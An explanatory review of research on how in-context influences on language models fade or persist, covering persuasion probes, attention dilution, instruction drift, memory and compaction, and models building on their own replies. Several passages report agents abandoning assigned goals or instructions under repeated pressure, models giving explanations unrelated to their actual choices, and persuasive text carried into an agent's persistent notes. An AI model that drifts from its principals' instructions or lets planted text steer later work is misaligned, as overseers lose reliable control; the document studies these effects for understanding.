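# Which kinds of in-context influence on language models fade and which stick

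## What it means for an influence on a model to last

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its context is all the text it can read when it produces the next token, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results. Changing the context can change the output. This is usually harmless and useful, as when a user mentions living in Norway and the model gives prices in kroner. But a web page, a stranger's email or an earlier stretch of argument can also alter what the model says or does. Researchers call such a change an in-context influence. Some in-context influences vanish within a few exchanges, while others last through hours of work or show up in sessions that began after the original text was gone.

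Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers it consists of, and ordinary use doesn't change them. A good argument slightly changes the brain of a person who hears it, but a model that processes one has exactly the same weights afterward. (A company may later train a new version on old conversations, which does change the weights, but that is a different subject.) So an influence can last only if the context still contains the words that caused it or other text derived from them.

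### Where the text stays

In a plain chat, the software around the model resends the whole conversation with each new message. When the model answers the fourth turn, it receives the third turn again rather than remembering it. If someone deletes that turn from the transcript, its influence disappears too, except for whatever later replies took from it.

An influence on an agent can outlast the text that caused it if a summary or saved note preserves it. An agent is a model that runs in a loop. It picks an action, such as a web search or a file edit, a tool carries out the action, and the result goes into the context before the model picks the next one. A long job can produce more text than the model can take in at once. One remedy is compaction, which replaces older context with a shorter summary. Many agents also have persistent memory, meaning notes in a file or database outside the context,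 which the software loads into later sessions. Suppose an agent reads a blog post arguing that a certain software library is unsafe. Compaction may remove the post but keep the line "avoid this library", and the same line may end up in a notes file that the software loads into every later session.

Experimenters use these facts both to maintain an influence and to remove it. In the debates of *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025), each agent receives a written "belief box" in every round, together with a level of open-mindedness and the entire conversation so far. The box contains the agent's position, which lasts from round to round because the program inserts it again each time. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026), who study how persuasion affects an agent's later work, restart their agents between trials so that nothing carries over, which psychologists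 can't do with human volunteers.

### Attitudes, persistence and resistance

Much of the vocabulary comes from the psychology of persuasion, which studies how attitudes change. Applied to a model, "attitude" means only a measurable disposition to answer or act in a certain way. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines a model's "beliefs" by what an outsider can observe, namely the answer it gives to a question and the action it picks from those available. For answers, a belief shift is a difference between p(y | x, ∅), the probability of answer y to question x when the context holds nothing else, and p(y | x, c), the same probability after some context c has built up. For actions, it is the equivalent difference.

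There is a serious case against borrowing even this much. A person's attitude persists when nobody is asking about it. It is connected to memories, feelings and other convictions, and the person usually has some stake in it. A model between uses is a file of numbers on a disk. Because it learned from a vast amount of human writing, it would produce fluent statements of opinion whether or not it had any underlying attitude. A new stance after an argument may be mere compliance, as Jeong and colleagues acknowledge about their own data. Different signs of conviction may also disagree. *Not One Belief* (2026) compares several on the same transcript, including the confidence a model states in words, the likelihood it assigns to its answer and a readout from its internal activity, and its subtitle refers to "dissociated confidence signals".

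The objection applies more to the word "belief" than to the measurements. Researchers can count how often an agent installs a library without settling whether it believes the library is unsafe.

Persistence is how much of an initial change remains at a later measurement if no one has argued against it in between. In the notation above, it compares p(y | x, c) with the probability of the same answer after some unrelated filler has followed c. Resistance is how well the change survives later counter-arguments or corrections, so it is measured with a rebuttal in place of the filler. A change can have one property without the other. For example, a model might keep a stance through fifty turns about cookery, then abandon it at the first "are you sure?". Or it might rebut every objection straight after reading an argument, but drift back to its usual answer twenty turns later without anyone objecting.

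Neither property guarantees an effect on later behaviour. Jeong and colleagues argued with agents about matters such as online privacy and then gave them unrelated work. A web research task took an average of 95.9 seconds after persuasion, 56% longer than the 61.5 seconds it took after a neutral conversation with the same number of turns. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of persuasion, because the neutral conversation itself shortened the task. With no earlier conversation the task took 83.1 seconds, so persuasion lengthened it by only about 15%. The set-ups that changed stated stances most durably did not reliably change the work most, and runs in which persuasion failed looked much like runs in which it succeeded. Earlier conversation can evidently alter how an agent works without altering the stance it reports, so testing stated stances is a poor substitute for observing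 what the agent does.

### The delayed-probe test

Most persuasion studies take one measurement before the message and one after it, according to *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026). Two measurements can show a change, but finding out whether it lasted requires a third after a delay.

Jeong and colleagues use a typical version of the test. The model receives a topic and two opposed claims, and must name the one it agrees with more. On climate geoengineering, for instance, claim A is that research should go ahead, and claim B is that the risks rule it out. Suppose the model picks A. It then receives a persuasive one-sentence argument for B, written by another model and at most 28 words long. The researchers immediately ask the original question again. They then insert eight unrelated question-and-answer exchanges, with questions drawn at random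 from a general collection, and ask the original question a third time. The test covers 56 pairs of claims, all on controversial matters with no objectively correct answer. This matters because on a factual question, a return to A might only mean that the model knew the answer all along.

Each trial is labelled by the pattern of its three answers. A-B-B counts as persisted, A-B-A as faded, and A-A-A as unchanged. The scheme has no label for A-A-B, although a delayed effect would produce that pattern. An example of a delayed effect is what psychologists call the sleeper effect, in which a message that people once discounted gains influence over time.

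The retention rate is the share of initial changes that are still there at the delayed probe:

retention rate = persisted / (persisted + faded)

The rate excludes unchanged trials, which makes it easy to misread. In an invented example, 100 trials include a persuasive message, and 100 control trials use a neutral text of the same length instead.

| | Persuasive message | Neutral text |
|---|---|---|
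| Changed at the immediate probe | 60 | 40 |
| Still changed after the delay (A-B-B) | 45 | 35 |
| Back to the first answer (A-B-A) | 15 | 5 |
| Unchanged (A-A-A) | 40 | 60 |
| Retention rate | 75% | 87.5% |

The message lost about half of its effect over the delay, although the left-hand column alone would suggest that it kept three quarters. At the immediate probe, 40 trials changed in the control, where no one argued for anything. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, and a repeated question is itself new text that can change a close decision. The message therefore accounts for about 20 extra changes at the immediate probe (60 minus 40) and about 10 after the delay (45 minus 35). This subtraction gives the average size of the effect, which is the quantity of interest, but doesn't identify which trials changed because of the message.

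Without any persuasion, models can change their answers even more often than random guessing would predict. In the experiment by Jeong and colleagues, gpt-4.1-nano produced 51.5% persisted and 28.6% faded trials with no persuasion, so it abandoned its first answer in 80% of trials. A model that tossed a coin at every probe would do so in only 50%, so something in the procedure must have pushed gpt-4.1-nano off its first choice, possibly just being asked again. For llama-3.1-8b, 86.7% of trials without persuasion persisted, a higher share than under any of the study's five persuasive tactics. Reported without its context, that figure would look like strong evidence of persuasion. The coin-tossing model would have a retention rate of 50%, so zero is the wrong baseline for any question with two options.

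Even after allowing for all this, a real effect remains for gpt-4.1-nano. The most durable tactic raised the persisted share to 69.4%, about 18 points above the control. But the models in the study are small and far behind the leading models of late 2026, and eight short exchanges are a brief delay for an agent that may work for hours. The study's design probably applies to such agents better than its numbers do.

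### Decay in people, and what replaces time for a model

When a message changes people's attitudes, they usually drift back towards where they started. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) measured this drift in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*. They randomly assigned 3,571 online participants to read one of five newspaper opinion pieces or, as a control, nothing, and asked for their views immediately, after 10 days and after 30 days. The effects had shrunk to about half their original size by day 10 but, to the researchers' surprise, had hardly shrunk further by day 30. Their tentative explanation is that an article brings certain considerations to the front of the reader's mind, which wears off, and also supplies information, which stays.

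Older laboratory experiments also found that persuasion fades in people. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled 15 data sets that compared people who had received a plain message with people who had received none. The groups differed by 0.56 standard deviations just after the message and by 0.34 at the delayed measurement, a drop of about 40%. Across the whole review, the first delayed measurement came 18 days after the message on average. People who received no message shifted by 0.08 standard deviations, which could be chance but is the human counterpart of a model changing its answers unprompted. The effect of an argument tends to last longer in people who think it through than in people who go by the speaker's status.

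The passage of time alone does not affect a model. If someone reopens a conversation after a month with the same weights and the same text, each possible next answer is as probable as it was before. So a delay for a model has to consist of changes to the text.

The simplest change between the message and the probe is more tokens. A log file of 50,000 tokens pushes the message further back and makes it a smaller share of the context. Adding turns is a different change, since the same amount of text can arrive as one long document or as forty exchanges. The forty exchanges include forty replies from the model, any of which may restate the stance or move away from it. Eight question-and-answer exchanges add both tokens and turns, so a test that uses them cannot separate the effects of the two.

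Compaction is more abrupt. It replaces the original text with a summary, so an influence can disappear in a single step or survive in a shorter, blunter form than the text that first caused it. A new session removes even more, because it starts with only the standing instructions, the new request and whatever persistent memory the software loads. An influence that left no trace in any of these is lost, however strong it was.

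There is therefore little reason to expect an agent to show the pattern that Coppock and colleagues found in newspaper readers, where an influence fell steeply at first and then leveled off. Added tokens and turns may weaken an influence gradually, but compaction and new sessions change it abruptly and can make it weaker or stronger. An influence that had almost faded from a long conversation can return at full strength if someone, or the agent itself, wrote it down early on. The note about the unsafe library, for example, still has the same words a year later, and a session that loads it starts with the advice fresh in its context.

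## Why earlier text loses its pull as the context grows

Adding unrelated text to a context tends to weaken the effect of what came before it, even though the model can still access every earlier word. This is largely because of attention, the operation that moves information between parts of the context.

### Attention and dilution

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token in the context. The network updates these hidden states in a series of layers, then predicts the next token from the hidden state of the last token. In each layer, the network scores how well each token's hidden state matches that of every earlier token, using a comparison it learned in training. It converts each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, then mixes information from the earlier tokens into that token's hidden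 state in proportion to the weights.

Because the weights add up to 1, each new token takes some of the weight that would have gone to the old ones. The simplest case is uniform attention, where every token gets the same weight. If a prompt of P tokens is followed by t more, its share of the attention is

share = P / (P + t)

A prompt's share of attention shrinks as the context grows, which researchers call dilution. If attention is spread evenly across tokens, a 30-token prompt gets half of it after 30 more tokens, about 3% after 1,000 (30/1,030) and 0.3% after 10,000.

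A trained model may weight a prompt much more heavily than the text after it, but a fixed preference only delays dilution. If each prompt token gets 100 times the weight of a later token, a prompt of P tokens followed by t later tokens gets 100P / (100P + t) of the attention. A 30-token prompt then still has 75% of the attention after 1,000 later tokens, but 3% after 100,000. The prompt keeps its share only if the model's preference for it grows with the context, or if the new text matches it well.

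### How fast the trace of a prompt fades

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how much of a prompt remains in a model's hidden states as more text follows. (The title refers to a theorem in physics that a black hole keeps only a few properties of the matter that formed it.) Xiang put the same human-written passage after two different prompts and compared the hidden states, so any difference that remained had to come from the prompts. If the model had written its own continuation of each prompt, the hidden states might have differed only because the continuations did.

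The main set of prompts contained 400 pairs, 100 of each of four kinds: a sentence and the same sentence with one word replaced, two paraphrases, an English sentence and its French translation, and two unrelated sentences. Eight different passages, each 1,024 or 2,048 tokens long, followed each pair. Xiang averaged the difference over the passages to isolate the part that comes from the prompt regardless of the text that follows. The models were small, with 160 million to 1.5 billion weights, and came from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families.

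The difference shrank roughly as a power law:

difference after t tokens ∝ t^(−α)

Beyond the first few layers, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models. At α = 0.6, about 8% of the difference at 16 tokens remains at 1,024 tokens, because the distance has grown 64-fold and 64^(−0.6) is about 0.08. Each doubling of the distance removes about a third of what is left. The first doubling takes only 16 tokens, but the last takes 512. Under uniform attention, the share of attention on a 30-token prompt would fall to about 4% of its starting value over the same stretch, so dilution alone would produce a decline fairly close to the one in trained models.

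A bigger difference between the prompts left a stronger trace, but the trace didn't fade more slowly. In layer 11 of Pythia-160m, α was 0.70 for two unrelated sentences and 0.69 for a single changed word. The kind of difference mattered somewhat more than its size, since paraphrases faded most slowly, at 0.59. A stronger trace still takes longer to fall to a given level. At α = 0.6, a trace ten times as strong takes about 46 times as many tokens to get there. If persuasive messages behaved like these prompts, a more forceful one would last longer only because its effect started out stronger. This is a guess, because Xiang measured hidden states, not stances.

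### Direct access and relay

A late token can get information from the prompt directly or by relay, Xiang's term for getting it from a token in between that has already absorbed some. Relay needs at least two layers. In the first, each token after the prompt picks up a little of the prompt's information, and in the second, later tokens can get that information from them. Direct access becomes diluted as the text grows, but relay need not, because the number of tokens carrying the information grows too.

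In a network with random weights, relay preserves the prompt's trace for a long time. In layer 11 of untrained Pythia-160m, it accounted for 97% of the squared late difference, and the relayed part hardly faded. Relay preserved less of the trace after training. The decay exponent α in that layer rose from 0.36 to 0.66 during training, which cuts the trace left at 1,024 tokens from about 22% of its value at 16 tokens to about 6%. Most of this change came within the first billion training tokens. In the finished model, relay still supplied about half of the late difference in the deeper layers. The direct and relayed parts partly cancelled each other there, so the rate at which either one fades is not very informative on its own.

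Training makes a network lose track of its prompt faster. Xiang suggests that this happens because coherent text gives the deeper layers something relevant to attend to nearby, which displaces the prompt. One experiment fits this idea but does not test it directly. When the sentences in the passages were shuffled, α for a one-word change fell from 0.60 to 0.48 in the last layer of Pythia-1b, so about 14% of the trace would survive instead of 8%. If Xiang is right, the type of filler matters in a delayed-probe test. Eight random questions, as in the experiment by Jeong and colleagues, may weaken the prompt's influence less than the same amount of connected work.

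### A proof about the very long run

Xiang also proved that the difference must eventually vanish. In a network with L layers it is at most

C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

where C is a constant that depends on the network. The argument goes layer by layer. The network rescales hidden states before comparing them, which puts a ceiling on the attention scores. This ceiling limits the prompt's share of attention to a constant times P/t. The difference in any layer then can't exceed the sum of three terms, each with its own constant: the difference at the same token one layer down, the average difference over the earlier tokens of the passage (which is relay), and the prompt's direct contribution, which shrinks as P/t. Averaging a quantity that falls as 1/t gives one that falls as (ln t)/t, so each round of relay adds at most one logarithm. As t grows without limit, division by t outweighs all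 the logarithms. The proof assumes that hidden states never come too close to zero before the rescaling, which Xiang checked on the measured texts but didn't prove.

The bound is too loose to be useful at practical lengths. For a network with 12 layers and 1,000 tokens of text, the logarithmic factor alone is about 10^14. Xiang estimates that the bound starts to constrain a trained model only when t is far larger than P times a factor of at least ten million. The longest measurement used 2,048 tokens. The α of 0.55 to 0.7 measured in a handful of small models is therefore consistent with the theorem but does not follow from it.

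The result also limits only what the prompt adds once the words after it are fixed. It doesn't cover the prompt's influence on those words. For example, a prompt can set the language of the model's replies, and this effect often survived when Xiang let the models write freely.

### Giving the prompt its attention back

Xiang tested whether dilution causes the fading by adding a bonus to the attention scores of the prompt's tokens. The bonus grows with the logarithm of the context length, so under uniform attention the prompt's share would stop shrinking. This nearly ended the fading in untrained Pythia-160m, where α in layer 11 fell from 0.35 to 0.06. In the trained model, α fell from 0.65 to 0.25, and to about zero when Xiang tuned the bonus separately for each attention head (one of the parallel comparisons that a layer makes).

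The tuned version badly damaged the model. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by at least 140%. The uniform bonus cost much less, especially at partial strength:

| Strength of the bonus | α in layer 11 | Trace left at 1,024 tokens, relative to 16 | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 7% | – |
| One quarter | 0.58 | 9% | 0.7% |
| One half | 0.48 | 14% | 2.6% |
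| Three quarters | 0.36 | 22% | 7.1% |
| Full | 0.25 | 35% | 16.1% |

(The third column is calculated from α.) To check whether any disturbance of this size would flatten the curve, Xiang gave the same bonus to an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt. At full strength, this raised perplexity by 10.3% but lowered α only to 0.53, and part of that drop probably came from relay, since those tokens already carried a trace of the prompt. The evidence that dilution is necessary for the fading in these networks is fairly good. When the prompts received the bonus, some of the rise in perplexity came from the test itself, because the passages were unrelated to the prompts and extra attention to the prompts was bound to hurt prediction.

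The bonus also changed behaviour. Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. Without the bonus, 31% of the outputs stayed entirely in French, compared with 94% at half strength. For the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%. But the share of the larger model's outputs that discussed the instruction in their second half also rose, from 19% to between 56% and 69%, partly because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended. In a more natural test with eight turns of conversation, the gains were too small to be certain with only 32 conversations per condition. A constant bonus of the same average size worked about as well as one that grew with the context, so the benefit seems to come from extra attention of either kind.

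### The same effect in a model's output

A trace in the hidden states does not necessarily affect what a model writes. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) examined the output directly by having Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals. They then kept each poem fixed and recalculated the model's probability for each token under a different prompt. A reworded request to write the poem changed the probabilities by 0.010 on average, and a request to rate the poem changed them by 0.034.

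The effect of asking for a rating shrank as the poem went on, from about 0.041 at token 10 to 0.020 at token 100 on the fitted curve. Marklová and colleagues fitted an exponential decay, in which the effect loses a constant fraction with every token and halves about every 84 tokens until it nears a small floor. They chose this form beforehand, assuming that each token dilutes the prompt by the same fraction, and 100 tokens are too few to distinguish it from a power law, so the fit does not contradict Xiang's power law. By token 1,000, the exponential part would be almost gone, while a power law with α = 0.6 would leave about 6% of the token-10 effect.

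In two of the five models tested, gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the effect of asking for a rating stayed well above the effect of rewording. Some influences of a prompt may therefore level off above zero, at least over the length of a short poem.

### Instruction drift

Developers first noticed fading as a practical problem with chatbots, which followed their system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, less and less as a conversation went on. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, called this instruction drift. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French", and substituted a test question at each round to check whether the chatbot still followed its instruction. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly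 within eight rounds, and LLaMA2-chat-70B also began to follow the other copy's instruction.

Li and colleagues suspected that earlier text loses influence because the model pays less attention to it. In one attention head of a smaller LLaMA2 model, the share of attention going to the system prompt stayed almost level while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If added tokens simply diluted attention evenly, the share would fall smoothly across turns. A new turn may therefore weaken earlier text more than the same number of tokens within one reply, though a single head is weak evidence. The result also showed only that attention and obedience declined together, not that one caused the other. Xiang's intervention later provided some causal evidence, but Xiang also warned that raw attention weights are a poor guide to how much information a model takes from a prompt.

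Those chatbots are far out of date, and newer models keep following instructions much more reliably in short conversations. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a rule such as answering in exactly three bullet points, then continued the conversation on the same subject without mentioning the rule. On average, 90.9% of answers at turn 3 both followed the rule and met the current request, and 90.0% still did at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, averaging 62.4% and losing 10 points over those turns.

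Longer conversations show more decline. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 50-turn conversations. Accuracy on a single rule fell by 26% on average from the first turn to the last, though by no more than 12% for Gemini, the best of the group. When the researchers replaced the rule partway through, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41. Uniform attention can't explain this, because it would give a short new rule only a tiny share of attention in such a long context. The models must favour recent text or recent instructions, so how far back a rule appears matters more than how long the context is. Accuracy then fell faster after a replacement than it had at the start, perhaps because the context was full of replies written under the old rule.

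The evidence from coding agents is less clear. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, analysed 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, most of them with an instruction to begin every function with a particular comment. On average, the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each function the agent wrote, which would more than halve them over 15 functions. But one task showed no overall trend and another a steep decline, and much of the drop came within the first three or four functions. McMillan also noticed the pattern only after collecting the data. Lengthening the instruction file from 25 lines to 500 had no detectable effect. If dilution by length were the main problem in such sessions, the longer file might have reduced compliance, although even 500 lines may be a small part of what the agent reads.

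Some agents barely drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents in a simulated stock market to maximise profit, then sent them messages for 30 steps urging them to reduce emissions instead. Apart from minor fluctuations, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its original goal. But several of those models abandoned the goal when they took over a transcript in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, so for them an example of drift affected behaviour more than a long context did.

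### Declines that dilution doesn't explain

Compliance with an instruction can fall because later requests push against it, which is easy to mistake for the instruction fading. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026), models wrote research proposals to a brief with strict limits while a simulated user kept asking for more novelty or another component. After six turns, these proposals scored about a third of a point lower for respecting the limits, on a scale from 0 to 4, than proposals from conversations in which the user only said "Continue". Both kinds of conversation had the same number of turns, so the requests themselves caused most of the drop in compliance. In the terms used earlier, this is a failure of resistance, but a study without the "Continue" conversations could have reported it as poor persistence.

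Errors can also accumulate without any instruction becoming less effective. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), accuracy over long runs fell geometrically with the number of steps in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. A constant chance of error at each step produces this pattern. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time.

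None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, and their results differ too much to support a general rate of fading for capable agents. They suggest, however, that length alone does less damage than one might expect from Xiang's hidden-state curves.

### Why this differs from human forgetting

Dilution reduces how much an earlier argument contributes to the next token by default, but the model still has every word of the argument as long as it remains in the context. By contrast, a person who heard an argument a month ago may remember little beyond its conclusion, and a reminder helps them reconstruct the rest, often with gaps.

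Studies of instructions show that models can usually still restate the rules they are breaking. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to restate the brief, including the limits that its proposals were breaking. The final restatements were 97.3% accurate on average. Zhu and Yuan used a similar method and found that in 88.6% of failures the model could still state the rule it had just broken.

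A question can bring back text that had almost stopped mattering because attention weights depend exponentially on the scores, so a modest rise in how well the old text matches has a large effect. Suppose a question about the subject of the 30-token prompt, which has 3% of the attention after 1,000 tokens, raises the scores of the prompt's tokens by 5. Each of their weights grows by a factor of e^5, about 148, before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, and the prompt's share rises to about 82%. A rise of 5 is well within the range of scores in the early layers of trained Pythia-160m, where the highest and lowest typically differ by 17 or 18.

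Xiang's passages were unrelated to the prompts, so the power law describes the influence of earlier text when nothing in the prompt refers back to it. The delayed probe in the persuasion experiments, by contrast, repeats both disputed claims, which directs attention back to the argument about them. A trace of 8% in the hidden states therefore doesn't imply a retention rate of 8%. Similarly, an agent that has read a post calling a software library unsafe might show no sign of it through hours of unrelated work, then avoid that library when it has to choose one.

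A model can retrieve earlier text and still be less influenced by it than before, as the broken rules show. When Kruthof had models review the brief partway through, some broke its limits less often afterward and others didn't. A rule about format is also at a disadvantage because a later question about cookery, for example, has little in common with an instruction to use three bullet points, whereas any question about geoengineering is a fresh cue for an earlier claim about it.

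## How a model's own replies carry an influence forward

Early text can also affect late text indirectly, through the replies in between. Suppose a user opens a chat by arguing that a software library is unsafe, and the model's first reply agrees. That reply stays in the context, so the second reply responds to the agreement as well as to the argument. By the tenth reply, the argument has lost much of its direct influence, which fades roughly as a power of the distance. But the context also holds nine replies that may assume the library is unsafe, and the latest of these is right next to the new text.

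### What survives when a model writes freely

Xiang's measurements of hidden states excluded any influence carried by the model's own text, because the same human-written passage followed both prompts. In a smaller experiment, Xiang let Qwen2.5-0.5B and Pythia-160m write their own continuations and tested whether the later text still revealed the prompt. The two prompts in each pair differed in a detail, phrasing, genre or language, and the model continued each one 32 times. A simple classifier then used word counts from a short stretch of the text (32 tokens for Qwen, 8 for Pythia) to guess which prompt the model had continued.

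At 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer tell the prompts apart by detail, phrasing or genre, but it still identified the language 81% of the time for Qwen and 84% for Pythia, against 50% for guessing. When the text after the prompt was held fixed, though, the trace of the prompt's language in the hidden states faded nearly as fast as the trace of a single changed word. Language lasted because a French prompt makes a French first sentence likely, and each French sentence makes another one likely. Even so, in each of the three scenes, between 4 and 11 of Qwen's 32 continuations switched language, mostly to Chinese.

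Counting words in such short stretches is a crude test. Almost any French word reveals the language, but a reader may need a whole paragraph to recognise a genre, so genre may have survived in a form the classifier didn't detect. Still, it makes sense that a property lasts if every new stretch of text expresses it. A stance on geoengineering would then persist like a language while the conversation stays on geoengineering, but fade more like a detail once it moves on to cookery.

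In a toy model, replies can preserve an influence as its source loses weight. An urn starts with two balls, one for the model's default stance A and one for an argument in favour of B. For each reply, a ball is drawn at random and sets the reply's stance, then goes back into the urn with another of the same kind. After 98 replies, the argument is one ball in 100, so its direct weight has shrunk to 1%, as it would under uniform attention. But the chance that the next reply takes stance B is still 50% on average, because the balls added by earlier replies preserve the argument's original share. Individual conversations vary widely, from almost all A to almost all B, depending largely on the first few draws.

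A real model also has a default in its weights, which a longer context doesn't weaken. If one reply in five takes stance A regardless of what is in the urn, the chance of B falls from 40% at the first reply to 19% after 98 replies. This decline is slow, but it would be much faster if replies depended less on earlier ones.

### Editing a model's earlier replies

Experimenters can measure how much a model's replies depend on its earlier ones by changing only the earlier replies. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a simple case in which models chose from ten numbered options, and the choice varied at random from run to run. When the researchers inserted a choice into the history, the model's later preference matched it in about 99% of runs. The model's explanations also matched the inserted choice, so the reason a model gives for a stance may have played no part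 in producing it.

The effect also appears in ordinary tasks. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, programming, mathematics and other problems, with the details of each problem spread over several turns. They then replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On problems with a pass-or-fail score, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of these reversals are noise, since the models didn't always give the same answer twice even at settings meant to remove randomness. The shorter history doesn't explain the effect. In a subset of 264 conversations, average scores rose by 0.069 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when each reply was a single "Acknowledged" and by 0.068 when they repeated the word to match the original length.

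Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time and let the model rewrite all the replies after it. About 58% of these replacements made no difference to the score. Among the rest, early replies mattered as much as late ones, with a correlation of −0.005 between a replacement's effect and its distance from the final request. If each reply affected the final answer only directly, late replies should have mattered more because of dilution. Early replies may have made up for this by influencing more of the later replies. However, the conversations had only about six replies before the final one, and the researchers had picked conversations in which the model did worse than when it got the whole problem at once.

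Real conversations show the same kind of carry-over, which *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) calls context pollution. In one case, a user asked for code that used one method of grouping data, then asked for a different method, and the model kept a setting that made sense only for the first. An AI judge found an error, assumption or habit carried over from earlier replies in 104 of 729 responses by GPT-5.2, or 14%. The researchers took the 96 cases in the three most common categories and replaced the model's earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. The carried-over problems disappeared in all 96, which is not very surprising, because the replacement also removed the mistakes the model could have copied. One response is more revealing. In it, GPT-5.2 apologised for the filler, writing that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier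 replies", so it evidently treated any text in its own turns as its own words.

On some tasks, reasoning before answering can keep a model's earlier mistakes from causing new ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models looked up numbers and kept a running total over many turns, and past mistakes in the context led to further mistakes. Dropping all but the most recent turns reduced this effect. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which builds on that work, larger models were just as prone to the effect, but it vanished when models worked through each step in writing before they answered. A model can recalculate a sum and ignore its previous answer, but it is less clear what it would recalculate on a contested moral question.

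### Commitment

People also tend to stand by what they have said. In one experiment, volunteers watched a cloud of moving dots and chose which of two broad directions it was moving in. When they then estimated the exact direction, their estimates leaned towards that choice. Psychologists have suggested that sticking to a choice saves effort, avoids regret and spares people the discomfort of contradicting themselves. *Attitude change* (Wood, 2000) cites a classic definition of normative influence as conforming to the expectations of another person, a group or oneself.

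Researchers can delete a model's first answer, whereas they can't make human volunteers forget theirs. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, using 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, each with two possible answers. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, answered each question once, received advice from a fictional second model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%, and then gave a final answer. In half the trials it could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx".

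| Share of trials in which the final answer differed from the first | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Advice for the other option | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| No advice | 0% | about 12% |
| All kinds of advice, first answer credited to another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

Showing the model its own answer made it much less likely to change that answer and raised the probability it assigned to it by 0.21, although the answer contained no new information. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the same answer to another model, so it depended on whose answer it appeared to be.

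The model wasn't just copying, either. When the researchers asked it to pick the even number out of two and showed it a wrong answer as its own, it corrected the answer 74.5% of the time. The odd "xx" wording also seems to have had little effect. It could have hinted at a problem with the hidden answer and so encouraged the model to change it, but the model's confidence stayed almost perfectly calibrated when the answer was hidden and no advice was given.

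A visible answer offers only limited protection against disagreement. Suppose the model is 75% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

0.75 × 0.3 / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 56%

so it should keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, which in this example would take it to about 27% and reverse the answer. The ratio was still 2.0 with the answer visible, after Kumaran and colleagues allowed for the boost from seeing it. In the terms used earlier, a model's own words help a stance persist but don't make it very resistant.

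GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them, but these models are old. The newer studies by Li and Huang and their colleagues support the general idea that models build on their own words, but they don't repeat the comparison between visible and hidden answers. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) adds newer evidence that models give way when someone disagrees. In that study, models judged other models' answers, and a challenger then argued against each verdict. The judges abandoned 45% of the verdicts that matched human preferences and 54% of those that didn't. Appeals to authority cut their agreement with people from 67% to 48%. In a version that balanced which side the challenges favoured, the worst drop was about 3 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the design.

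### Compliance and internalization

A person who agrees out loud may not have changed their mind. The psychologist Herbert Kelman studied this difference in the 1950s, and *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) looks back on the main experiments. In one, seventh-grade students heard a message about comic books that went against their views, then wrote essays giving their own opinion. Some were strongly encouraged to support the message and assured of a reward for doing so, while others had more freedom. The students under strong pressure wrote more essays in favour of the message, but a later questionnaire showed less change in their attitudes.

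Kelman eventually distinguished three ways of accepting influence. In compliance, people go along to gain a reward or approval, and the new behaviour appears only when the persuader might be watching. In identification, they go along because of their relationship to the persuader, and the behaviour appears when they are thinking about that relationship. In internalization, they accept the new view because it fits their own values, and it appears whenever the subject comes up.

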